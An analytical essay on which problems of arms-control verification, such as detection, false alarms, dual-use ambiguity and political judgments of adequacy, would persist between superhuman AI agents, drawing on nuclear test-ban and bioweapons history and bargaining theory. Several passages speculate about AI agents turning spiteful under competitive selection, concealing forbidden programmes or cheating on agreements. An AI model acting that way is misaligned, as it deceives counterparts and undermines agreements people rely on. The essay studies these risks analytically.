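# Which Verification Problems of Human Arms Control Would Persist Among Superhuman AI Agents

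## What is arms-control verification, and what would superhuman agents change about it?

Arms control is military cooperation between parties that may one day fight each other. The most widely used definition comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) quotes. Schelling and Halperin start from the premise that relations with a potential enemy are never pure conflict. Both sides may want to avoid war, both pay for the arms race, and both would suffer less if any war stayed small. So rivals may agree to cap a weapon, ban it, or restrict where they keep it and how they test it. Such an agreement needn't shrink anyone's arsenal. *The Future of Arms Control*, an early paper on the subject, acknowledges that the level of armament may not fall at all by some measures.

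Each party to an arms-control agreement wants to know whether the other is keeping it, and neither can take the other's word. Monitoring means gathering information about what another party is doing, and verification means using that information to judge whether that party is keeping the agreement. Enforcement means making a violator stop or cancelling whatever it gained.

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) lists five components of a verification regime, which overlap in practice. The treaty text defines what counts as compliance. Monitoring then supplies data, much of it from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and interception equipment. States would run these anyway for ordinary intelligence, whereas on-site inspections exist only because a treaty provides for them. Analysts sort the data, compare sources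 and try to resolve ambiguities. Political leaders evaluate the result, and if they conclude that the other side has broken the treaty, they decide how to respond.

Verification aims for less than certainty. The American standard has been to detect militarily significant violations early enough to respond and offset the threat. Paul Nitze, an arms control negotiator under Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that a new missile treaty gave him high but not perfect confidence.

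Detecting a possible treaty violation can be easier than resolving it, as *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) shows with the case of a Soviet radar in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required both sides to put large early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outward, so that neither could use them to run a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States spotted one being built well inland, near Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet Union replied that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and offered a definition of "periphery" that would have covered Krasnoyarsk. The radar was unsuitable for running a missile defence, so its military significance was doubtful. The United States still pressed the charge hard, both because it had legitimate worries about Soviet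 compliance elsewhere and because the accusation helped it defend a missile-defence plan of its own that did not fit the treaty. Eventually the Soviet Union admitted the violation and returned to compliance.

The US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties set up commissions where the two sides could talk, but no independent body to collect data, settle disputes or enforce compliance. Each side judged the other's compliance for itself and could, as a last resort, withdraw. Podvig and Woolf conclude from three disputes, two of which the parties resolved, that the outcome often depends more on politics than on technical evidence. Three cases chosen as illustrations can't establish how often, but they make it hard to believe that better satellites would have been enough to settle such disputes.

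### Two kinds of nuclear verification

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates two quite different practices that people often mix up when they look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. In the first, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear energy programmes are civilian. Its main task is to detect in good time whether a country has diverted enough nuclear material to matter for a weapon. Panda and McKeon call this intra-state verification because it examines what happens inside one country's programme.

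The other practice is between states. Rivals agree on a limit, and each checks the other's compliance. The methods vary by treaty. Checks under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 were extremely intrusive, while the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban works entirely at a distance. New START, the US–Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, combined remote and on-site methods. According to the Congressional Research Service, in the treaty's first eleven months the two countries exchanged more than 1,700 notifications, the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia, and Russia carried out 17 in the United States.

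That treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving Washington and Moscow with no bilateral limit on their strategic arms, as Lewis and Stein (2026) point out in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

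Two AI agents of similar power would look more like the pair of rivals than like a country under IAEA safeguards, because no agency would stand above them. But rivals also face the IAEA's problem of telling permitted work from forbidden work, so both practices are relevant. Panda and McKeon judge from their own experience in the nuclear field that technology has limited verification, but that the main obstacles have been political, at home and abroad. If they are right, better instruments will help states less than one might hope. It is less clear what this implies for agents that have no parliaments or electorates.

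### What superhuman agents might do better

A superhuman AI agent is an AI system that acts on goals and exceeds the best humans in perception, reasoning and planning. Such agents might have three advantages over governments in checking each other.

The most obvious advantage of superhuman agents would be in perception. They could run more sensors and pick out fainter traces in the data. Better reasoning would help most with analysis, where humans now struggle because a state collects far more images and signals than its staff can study closely. An agent could go through all of it. It could also work out what a rival would have to do to hide a forbidden programme, and look for signs of that. But a rival with the same abilities would also be better at hiding.

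The remaining advantage is that agents, unlike human leaders, can be copied because they are software. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) suggests that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make copies of itself and let a rival study them until the rival was satisfied that it understood the AGI's commitments. This advantage doesn't come from intelligence, which may even reduce it. What a very complex agent would fight over might depend on so many factors that nobody could summarise them. A rival could then find out only by simulating the agent in one situation after another, which would take a lot of computation. The rival would also need some way to tell that the copy was genuine.

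The effect of superhuman agents on verification depends largely on whether they act for themselves or for a state. An agent with its own goals is itself the party to the agreement, so a rival that inspects its mind is inspecting what will decide whether to comply. An agent that acts for a state is an adviser, a negotiator or an inspector. The state has aims the agent may not share and secrets it may not know, and can switch the agent off. Better perception and reasoning help in both cases, but being able to read the agent's mind helps much less when it acts for a state, because the state decides whether to comply.

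### Why rational parties fight or arm

Everyone who fights a war loses something by fighting, so whatever division of the spoils the war ends in, both sides would have done better to agree on that division beforehand. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) is the standard treatment of why rational states sometimes fail to do this. The same question applies to superhuman agents, which might seem to need no verification because they are intelligent enough to see that conflict is wasteful and settle.

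Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the fighting does harm worth *a* to A and *b* to B. A therefore expects *p* − *a* from war, and B expects 1 − *p* − *b*. Suppose instead that A gets a share *x* without a fight and B gets the rest. A prefers this to war if *x* is more than *p* − *a*, and B prefers it if *x* is less than *p* + *b*. Because *a* and *b* are both above zero, some *x* always satisfies both conditions. For example, if *p* is 0.6 and *a* and *b* are each 0.1, both sides prefer any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. The width of that range, *a* + *b*, is the surplus, which is what the parties together gain from an agreement compared with having none. The argument assumes that the thing can be divided and that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake.

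Fearon wrote about war, but the same puzzle arises for arming. Suppose A and B each spend 0.05 on new weapons and the two build-ups cancel out, so *p* stays at 0.6. Both are 0.05 worse off than if they had agreed not to build. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman later modelled arms control as a bargain of this kind.

Fearon argues that the lack of a world government is an incomplete explanation for war. It explains why states can fight, but not why they would choose to when a less destructive settlement is available. Similarly, the lack of anyone in charge of AI agents would not fully explain why they would fight.

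His own answer has two main parts. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They also face commitment problems, in which a party would gain from being bound to a promise but cannot make the promise believable. He allows a third possibility, that some prizes cannot be divided, but finds it less convincing. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are commitment problems too. For example, two claimants to a holy site could toss a coin for it, but the loser would have no reason to honour the result.

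Clifton and colleagues extend Fearon's list to AI agents. They call a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for every party, and they trace costly conflict between rational agents to private information, inability to commit, or miscoordination. They believe this list of causes is complete apart from a few implausible edge cases, though they argue for it informally and don't prove it. They treat conflict-seeking preferences separately, because an agent that likes conflict enough may not find it costly.

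Private information can lead to war. Suppose A thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that B has a hidden weapon, which would cut A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.3. If A demands only 0.4, even an armed B will accept. If A demands 0.65, an unarmed B will give in, but an armed B will fight. The higher demand is worth about 0.6 to A on average, so A makes it and accepts a one-in-ten chance of war. Announcing the weapon would not convince A, because an unarmed B would make the same announcement.

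Inability to commit can lead to war even when everyone knows everything. Suppose both sides know that B is growing. In five years, A's chance of winning will have dropped to 0.3, and the most A could then keep without a fight will be 0.4. Fighting today is worth 0.5 to A. B doesn't want a war now and would gladly promise never to use its future strength, but once it is strong it will have no reason to keep the promise. A therefore attacks, even though neither side has made a mistake.

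Agents that can bind themselves perfectly can still miscoordinate. Suppose A irrevocably commits to fight unless it receives 0.65 of the prize, while B, not yet knowing this, commits to fight unless it receives 0.45. Either demand alone would have left the other side better off than war, but together they add up to 1.1, more than the whole prize, so the agents fight. Both would have preferred any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war, and a greater ability to make binding threats would not have helped. Clifton and colleagues suggest that agents could reduce this problem with conditional commitments, such as a rule that they move to another round of bargaining if their demands clash.

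Spite is the simplest conflict-seeking preference. Suppose A counts every unit that B loses as half a unit gained for itself. The smallest share A will accept then rises from 0.5 to about 0.57, which narrows the range of possible deals. If both agents weigh the other's loss as heavily as their own gain, the range closes altogether. Clifton and colleagues think such extremes are unlikely and worry more about milder spite, because a narrower range leaves less room for the errors and doubts that the other causes of conflict produce. They say an AI system might become spiteful if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, since an agent can then gain by harming an opponent, even if it also loses something itself.

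Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why very capable agents might not solve these problems by showing each other what they know and binding themselves. Agents may learn to start destructive conflicts before they learn to inspect one another or redesign themselves. In a race, an agent that stops to make itself more transparent may fall fatally behind. And some agents may be too complex to disclose themselves in a form that others can check. The first two obstacles are transitional, but the third might be permanent.

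Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same bargaining approach to conflict between AI and humanity. It finds information failures especially likely, partly because AIs and humans analyse information differently. Two AI agents might be more alike, but agents from different developers needn't be.

### A test for sorting the difficulties

Some difficulties of arms control come from what the parties fail to see or work out, and others come from their goals. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that every party could perceive and reason without limit but kept the same goals, and ask whether the difficulty would remain. Physical constraints would not change, so a factory would still take as long to build and a missile as long to arrive.

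The supposition is generous, since no real agent will see everything, especially when an equally capable rival is trying to hide. If a difficulty persists even under this supposition, there is good reason to expect it among real superhuman agents. But if it disappears, real agents might still face some of it, depending on how far they fall short of the ideal.

If two agents each promise not to build a certain weapon, the result of the test depends on what they want. The table shows how much one agent values each outcome under two sets of goals. A fearful agent would rather nobody had the weapon, while an ambitious agent would most like to be the only one that has it.

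| Outcome | Value to a fearful agent | Value to an ambitious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 4 | 4 |
| It builds alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| Only the other builds | 0 | 0 |

Two fearful agents can both end up armed even though both would prefer a world without the weapon. If an agent cannot see what the other is doing and puts the chance that the other is keeping its promise at *q*, then keeping its own promise is worth 4*q* and building is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Keeping the promise is better only when *q* is above two thirds, so an agent that is 60 per cent confident will build, and so will its counterpart if it has similar doubts. If the agents had no limits of perception, this problem would disappear. Each could see that the other was not building and could wait, provided that a late start would not be ruinous. Each could also learn that the other was fearful and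 not ambitious, and uncertainty about that may have been the main worry.

If both agents are ambitious, however, building is the better choice at every value of *q*. Even when an agent is certain that the other has kept its promise, building yields 5 and not building yields 4, so removing its doubts about its rival doesn't make cheating less attractive. Perfect monitoring could still help indirectly if the rival noticed the work begin and responded before it was finished, because then neither agent would be the only one with the weapon for long. But that depends on how quickly each can build and whether responding is worthwhile for the rival, and monitoring alone determines neither. An ambitious agent might also try to prove its promise by letting the other read its code, though this would be a way to bind itself rather than an improvement in monitoring.

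If the agents act for states, the values in the table are the states' values. An agent could let its counterpart inspect its whole mind and prove that it does not intend to build the weapon, but its government could still order one from a laboratory the agent does not know about. So when agents act for states, the test has to treat the state as the party whose goals stay fixed, and the agent as one of the tools the state uses to observe and reason.

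## Which problems of detection would sharper observation remove?

If every party could see and reason without limit, detection would presumably be the first difficulty to disappear. The twentieth century provides a partial test of this idea, because governments became far better at watching one another from a distance, and this changed the agreements they could make.

### Watching from outside

National technical means detect physical traces from a distance. Satellites photograph shipyards and missile silos, radars track missile tests, and seismometers record the waves from underground explosions thousands of kilometres away. Analysts then infer what caused the traces.

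The watched party can obstruct observation. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, ending hope of a nuclear test ban at that month's Paris summit (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. In both, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification or impede them by deliberate concealment. Neither side had to change its existing construction practices to give the other a better view.

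A promise not to blind satellites protects them and also removes an ambiguity. If blinding a satellite were legal, a state that did it could claim to be guarding some unrelated secret. Once a treaty forbids it, blinding is a violation whatever the state is hiding. Superhuman agents would need the same promise, because however good an agent is at reading images, it learns nothing from a satellite its rival has disabled. Whether the rival leaves the satellite alone depends on what the rival would gain by disabling it.

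Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call an agreement that relies only on such unilateral monitoring a closed deal. In an open deal, the monitored party grants access. They argue that closed deals happen only where unilateral monitoring is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. If a state could build the forbidden weapon quickly, or if the weapon would greatly shift the balance of power, its rival needs to see more.

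Between the world wars, the Washington and London naval treaties limited capital ships, the largest class of warship, without providing for inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty thought inspections clearly unnecessary for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies would miss a small excess of tonnage, but that hardly mattered, and a large excess would be visible. The same powers never managed to limit their armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft and trained reservists made military strength hard to judge, and inspections would have exposed weaknesses.

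Missiles followed a similar pattern. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but SALT I set comparable limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites that entered service in between and could reliably watch missiles in fixed silos. The comparison is imperfect, because the Soviet Union was far behind in 1964 and a freeze would have kept it there, whereas by 1972 it had largely caught up. But intermediate-range missiles support the satellite explanation. They were smaller, and their launchers could move at night without being seen by the satellites of the day, so the 1987 treaty banning them needed inspectors.

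An agent that could track every mobile launcher through the night could accept a closed deal where the superpowers needed an open one. This is probably the most straightforward benefit of sharper observation.

### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban negotiations of 1958 to 1963 came to grief over instruments that were not quite good enough. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could all detect explosions in the atmosphere or under water from far away. Underground explosions were harder, because they shake the ground much as earthquakes do. When scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to design a monitoring system, they had data from just one contained underground nuclear test, an American shot called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT.)

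*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the Geneva scientists hoped to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should first move it down at some stations. The scientists estimated that, with some 170 monitoring posts, this difference would identify 90 per cent of events as large as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviet side put at 20 a year and the American side at 100. The test later proved very unreliable, because background noise often hides which way the ground moved first.

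New American tests that autumn made the problem look much worse. Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero.

The United States wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically. The Soviet Union regarded inspectors as spies and wanted the two governments to set the number of inspections by political agreement. In 1960 the United States accepted an annual quota and asked for 20 inspections in the Soviet Union. It based that number on inspecting a sample of the unidentified events, which was a fifth of them according to Burr and Montford, but probably 30 per cent according to Richards and Zavales. The Soviet Union offered three inspections, then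 withdrew the offer in November 1961, according to a chronology in Time. By then both sides had resumed testing.

Meanwhile, a large American research programme was improving seismology. Seismologists cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and expected to identify all but 10 to 15 events of that size. The United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten inspections.

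Then the two sides misunderstood each other. In the autumn of 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean spoke informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, without an interpreter. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviets apparently thought Washington would accept two to four inspections, while Dean maintained he had said eight to ten. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy to accept the supposed offer, but Kennedy said no one had made it.

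Ten private meetings the following January, listed in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, did not produce agreement on the number of inspections. William Foster, who led the American side, complained that Moscow had not offered more than three since 1959, while Washington had halved its demand. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records his warning that a quota would be futile if other rules could block the inspections. In February the United States lowered its demand to seven. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on procedures, but Moscow would not go above three, and in July Khrushchev refused to allow any.

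The three governments gave up on banning underground tests and in August 1963 signed a ban on all others. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* points out that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections. The treaty itself does not mention verification. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

By the late 1960s, better seismology had brought monitoring up to the standard that Washington had wanted in 1963. Surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth, are much weaker from underground explosions than from earthquakes of otherwise similar strength. A study published in 1963 compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions and found that most of the earthquakes made surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from any explosion. Specialists in quarry blasts had noticed related differences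 years earlier, so a superhuman analyst might have spotted the method in 1958, but would have had trouble confirming it with data from only one nuclear test.

Sharper observation might not have produced a treaty. The Harvard Crimson wrote in March 1963 that advances in seismology already made the American insistence on inspections seem unwarranted, but the United States kept insisting on them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted to keep testing to stay ahead in weapons technology, an objection that better seismometers could not have met.

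### How well discrimination works now

The organisation set up to verify the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 307 of its planned 337 monitoring facilities in operation (CTBTO, 2026). Its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a tenth of the yield the Geneva scientists had hoped to reach. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in this network, though an undetected test would not be among the known failures.

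Software now does some of the sorting. Kharita, Denolle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, trained models to sort signals from the Pacific Northwest into earthquakes, explosions, noise and surface events such as avalanches. The best models were right over 92 per cent of the time and also performed well on weak signals. The explosions were not nuclear tests, which provide far fewer examples for training.

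The old argument continues over tests below 500 tonnes. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site, and China called the charge groundless. The CTBTO's network had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart, too weak for it to assess their cause with confidence. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also found a small signal. Its waves had the proportions expected from an explosion, but natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when the data come from a single good station. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

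### Why most alarms may be false

An accuracy of 92 or even 99 per cent can be nearly useless when violations are rare. Suppose an agent watches 10,000 sites and one is breaking the agreement. Its test catches a real violation 99 per cent of the time and wrongly flags an innocent site 1 per cent of the time. The agent should expect 0.99 true alarms and, from the other 9,999 sites, about 100 false ones. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 99.99), or about 1 per cent.

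| | 1% false alarms | 0.001% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Expected true alarms | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Expected false alarms | about 100 | about 0.1 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | about 1% | about 91% |

Catching every violation instead of 99 per cent of them would barely change the first column. Almost all the benefit comes from avoiding false accusations, and the 1958 scientists' system was weak on this point. It would have identified at least 90 per cent of five-kiloton events but still led to perhaps 100 demands for inspection a year, according to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*.

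An agent can also cut false alarms by checking again. If it runs a second test of the same quality on every flagged site, about half of the remaining alarms are real. A third test raises this to 99 per cent, and the agent still has a 97 per cent chance of catching a violation. But this works only if the tests are independent. Whatever made a compliant site look suspicious in one photograph will probably do so again when the agent re-examines that photograph, so the agent would need a different kind of evidence, such as a reading from another sensor or a visit.

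### Misread evidence and missing evidence

Some of the worst errors of the test-ban years came from misreading records that already existed. In December 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton nuclear device 350 metres below New Mexico. Seismologists calculated from the waves that it had happened about 130 kilometres down, a depth that would have marked it as an earthquake, because they assumed that waves travel through the Earth's crust at the same speed everywhere. Two months earlier, at least seven stations outside the Soviet Union had recorded its first underground nuclear test, but the test did not appear widely on lists of Soviet tests until the 1980s. A superhuman agent should be much better at both locating explosions and identifying them in existing records.

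Another mistake was in estimating the size of explosions from their magnitude. In 1960 Washington proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75. Romney's formula for the magnitude *m* of an explosion of *Y* kilotons was *m* = 3.9 + 0.67 log *Y*, which put the limit at about 19 kilotons. For the main Soviet test site, seismologists later arrived at *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, which gives 2.5 kilotons. The limit would have bound the Soviet Union far more tightly than Washington realised. But in 1960 there was no nuclear explosion at that site to measure. An agent could have suspected from large chemical explosions elsewhere in the Soviet Union that the formula was wrong for the test site, but it could not have known by how much.

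The 2020 case is harder still, because Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, says there may have been a test too small for the network to detect, a test the analysts missed, or no test at all. Better inference would help if the analysts missed a test. It might also help with a test below the network's usual threshold, because software can search the records for faint signals shaped like those of earlier events. Liang cites an estimate that such comparisons might reveal explosions of a few tonnes at known test sites. If there are no earlier events to compare, or if noise has swamped the signal, more reasoning cannot recover what the instruments failed to record.

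Inspectors could look for other evidence on the ground, but the treaty allows these inspections only once it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications. Observation from a distance does not solve this problem, because inspectors can collect the evidence only if states agree to grant access.

Finding no traces of a violation is informative only to the extent that a violation would have left them. Coe and Vaynman write that American intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had been good at concealment before, so the lack of direct evidence did little to reassure the agencies. A superhuman agent could work out more precisely what traces a weapons programme ought to leave, which would make their absence more reassuring. But a decision to start a programme next year leaves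 no trace at a test site or a factory.

A superhuman rival would also get better at hiding, and nobody knows whether intelligence would help hiding more than detection. Governments are still working to improve detection. In September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

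### How much verification is enough?

To estimate roughly how much more seven inspections would detect than three, suppose seismologists could not identify 12 events in a year and one of them was a secret test. If inspectors picked events at random and always recognised a test when they visited the site, three inspections would have a 25 per cent chance of finding it and seven a 58 per cent chance. With two secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 45 and 85 per cent. Real inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious events. Even with these percentages, a government would still have to decide whether three inspections were enough.

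The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues in *The Politics of Verification* (1999) that no technical finding can settle whether verification is adequate. Calling it "adequate" means judging that the agreement's benefits justify the remaining risk of undetected cheating, and people who disagree about the value of arms control will judge that differently. Opponents can always ask for more certainty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) interprets the 1963 test ban negotiations in much the same way, treating the three annual inspections the Soviet Union offered and the seven the United States wanted as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

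The American record offers a good deal of support for this. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, saw some risk in his own government's position on inspections but thought the country would be in more danger without a treaty. The Joint Chiefs, with access to the same seismology, thought continued testing was central to national security. In August 1962, according to the State Department's *Disto 727 from Geneva, August 16*, American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that they were not seeking perfection, but needed verification that would give some confidence to Congress and the public as well as to officials.

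Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block an agreement only because the other side, fearing for its secrets, refuses the inspections that would satisfy them. This explains much of the Soviet position. It explains the Joint Chiefs' position less well, because they might have opposed a ban even with unlimited inspections.

Superhuman agents with goals of their own would not have to win over a legislature, and they could state their probabilities and stakes exactly. That would remove arguments like the one over Romney's earthquakes, but the agents might still not care equally about the remaining risk. Suppose a treaty would save each of two agents 2 units, and an undetected violation would cost its victim 30. They agree on how probable such a violation is. One agent weighs the expected loss against the gain, so it accepts the treaty if the probability is below 6.7 per cent. The other,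 more cautious, counts the loss double, so its limit is 3.3 per cent, and neither has made an error that the other could point out.

They can still bargain over the difference. At a probability of 4 per cent, the treaty is worth 0.8 to the bolder agent and −0.4 to the cautious one, so a payment of 0.5 from the bolder agent to the cautious one leaves both better off. At 5 per cent the values are 0.5 and −1, and no payment would leave both better off. Better monitoring would help by lowering the probability, and the agents would know exactly how far it had to fall. But even if the cautious agent could state its preferences exactly, it would have a reason to exaggerate its caution to get a larger payment, much as Washington asked for seven inspections when Kennedy would have considered five.

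More of Gallagher's argument applies to agents that act for states. An agent could correctly tell a government that a violation had a 4 per cent chance of escaping notice. Officials, legislators and voters would then have to decide whether that risk was acceptable, and some would oppose the treaty anyway.

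## Would superhuman agents be able to tell civilian from military uses?

An observer can see an object clearly and still not know its purpose. A rocket can carry a satellite or a warhead, and a fermenter can grow vaccine or anthrax. Such items are dual-use, meaning they can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, yet states have limited warships, missiles and nuclear material. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers an explanation of why dual use prevents some agreements and not others.

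### Two properties of a technology

Vaynman and Volpe rate each technology on two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the objects look like, whether the military and civilian versions share a production process, whether armed forces deploy them in recognisable ways, and how quickly an owner could convert one into the other. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in military and civilian life. A technology with many uses and a low cost per unit tends to be highly integrated.

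Low distinguishability makes violations harder to detect, so the parties need more monitoring. High integration makes monitoring more dangerous, because inspectors checking one weapon may learn about many other weapons and products. The combinations of high and low distinguishability and integration lead to four predictions.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects (long-range missiles after 1970) | Modest prospects, with little or no inspection (warships) |
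| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities (nuclear material) | A "dead zone" where agreements fail (anti-satellite weapons) |

To test the predictions, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons in the modern era. They split technologies that had changed greatly over time into separate cases, for a total of 29. They rated each case high or low on both properties, then checked treaty texts, negotiating records and declassified documents to see whether the expected obstacles had come up.

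Only two cases had the most favourable combination, and both produced agreements. Five fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced a treaty, which has no verification provisions. In the largest group, 16 cases, civilian and military uses were easy to tell apart but the technology was highly integrated. States in these cases often relied on their own intelligence, or limited inspectors to certain ports, certain zones or a set number of years.

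The pattern fits the theory, but the same researchers rated both the technologies and the outcomes, and they knew the history. Their ratings also move rockets to the favourable group in 1970, just before the superpowers agreed to limit them. The negotiating records are better evidence because they show officials facing the obstacles the theory predicts.

In 1978 and 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans replied that they would never use the shuttle for sabotage, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. Those talks failed, as did two later rounds. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive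 ban, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that inspections might reveal too much.

### Silos and fermenters

Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to a change in the rockets than to better satellites in explaining why the superpowers could limit missiles in 1972 but not in 1964. By 1962 American intelligence had found the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both its space and missile programmes as part of a missile freeze, and the Soviet Union refused.

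By the early 1970s, space rockets and military missiles had become different enough that American analysts could easily tell the programmes apart, and Washington stopped asking for inspections. Space rockets were larger and took off from well-known pads surrounded by support equipment, while the military kept its missiles in hardened underground silos, which have no obvious peaceful use. The two explanations are compatible, because analysts still needed photographs of the silos to see the difference.

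By contrast, a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine or an insecticide can also grow them for a weapon. Iraq built a plant called Al Hakam to make biological weapons and began mass-producing anthrax there in 1989. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told United Nations inspectors that the plant made animal feed and a bacterial insecticide. The products it showed them were professionally made, and according to the Middle East Policy Council, the inspectors needed four more years to discover the plant's real purpose.

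The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that the plant had design features an animal-feed factory did not need. Richard Spertzel, who led the inspectors' bioweapons team, found the fermenters suspiciously small, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze*. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, never got a good explanation of why the plant could dry material into particles too fine for an efficient insecticide. A superhuman inspector would probably have put these clues together much faster.

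Some of what Vaynman and Volpe call low distinguishability reflects the limits of the observer. The nerve agent sarin and the industrial chemical ethylene glycol are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids, but a chemist with a sample can tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe hold monitoring ability constant when they rate technologies, and some of their ratings would change with a much better observer. But the time it takes to convert an item doesn't depend on who is watching. In 1964 a perfect observer would still have found that the same Soviet booster could carry either a satellite or a warhead.

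### Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing or possessing biological weapons, but it set up no standing body to verify compliance. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult that member or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The drafters left verification out because it would have required on-site inspections that the Soviet Union would not accept.

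In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that Washington agreed to this because it had seen little military value in biological weapons and had already decided to give up its own, so it assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat. But the Soviet Union ran a massive secret programme. In 1979 anthrax broke out near one of its illicit facilities, in Sverdlovsk, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. Russian diplomats were still repeating this story after President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that offensive work had gone on there.

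From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected it on 25 July 2001. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Ambassador Donald Mahley explained that the United States had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and that they changed too often for anyone to keep a reliable list. Almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work.

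Mahley thought chemical weapons were an easier case. Only a limited number of plants make their main ingredients, for economic reasons, and these plants need recognisable equipment because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. Inspectors can visit all of them regularly, and any plant a government has not declared looks suspicious for that reason alone. In biology, Mahley said, even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give reliable information and would put biodefence work and trade secrets at risk.

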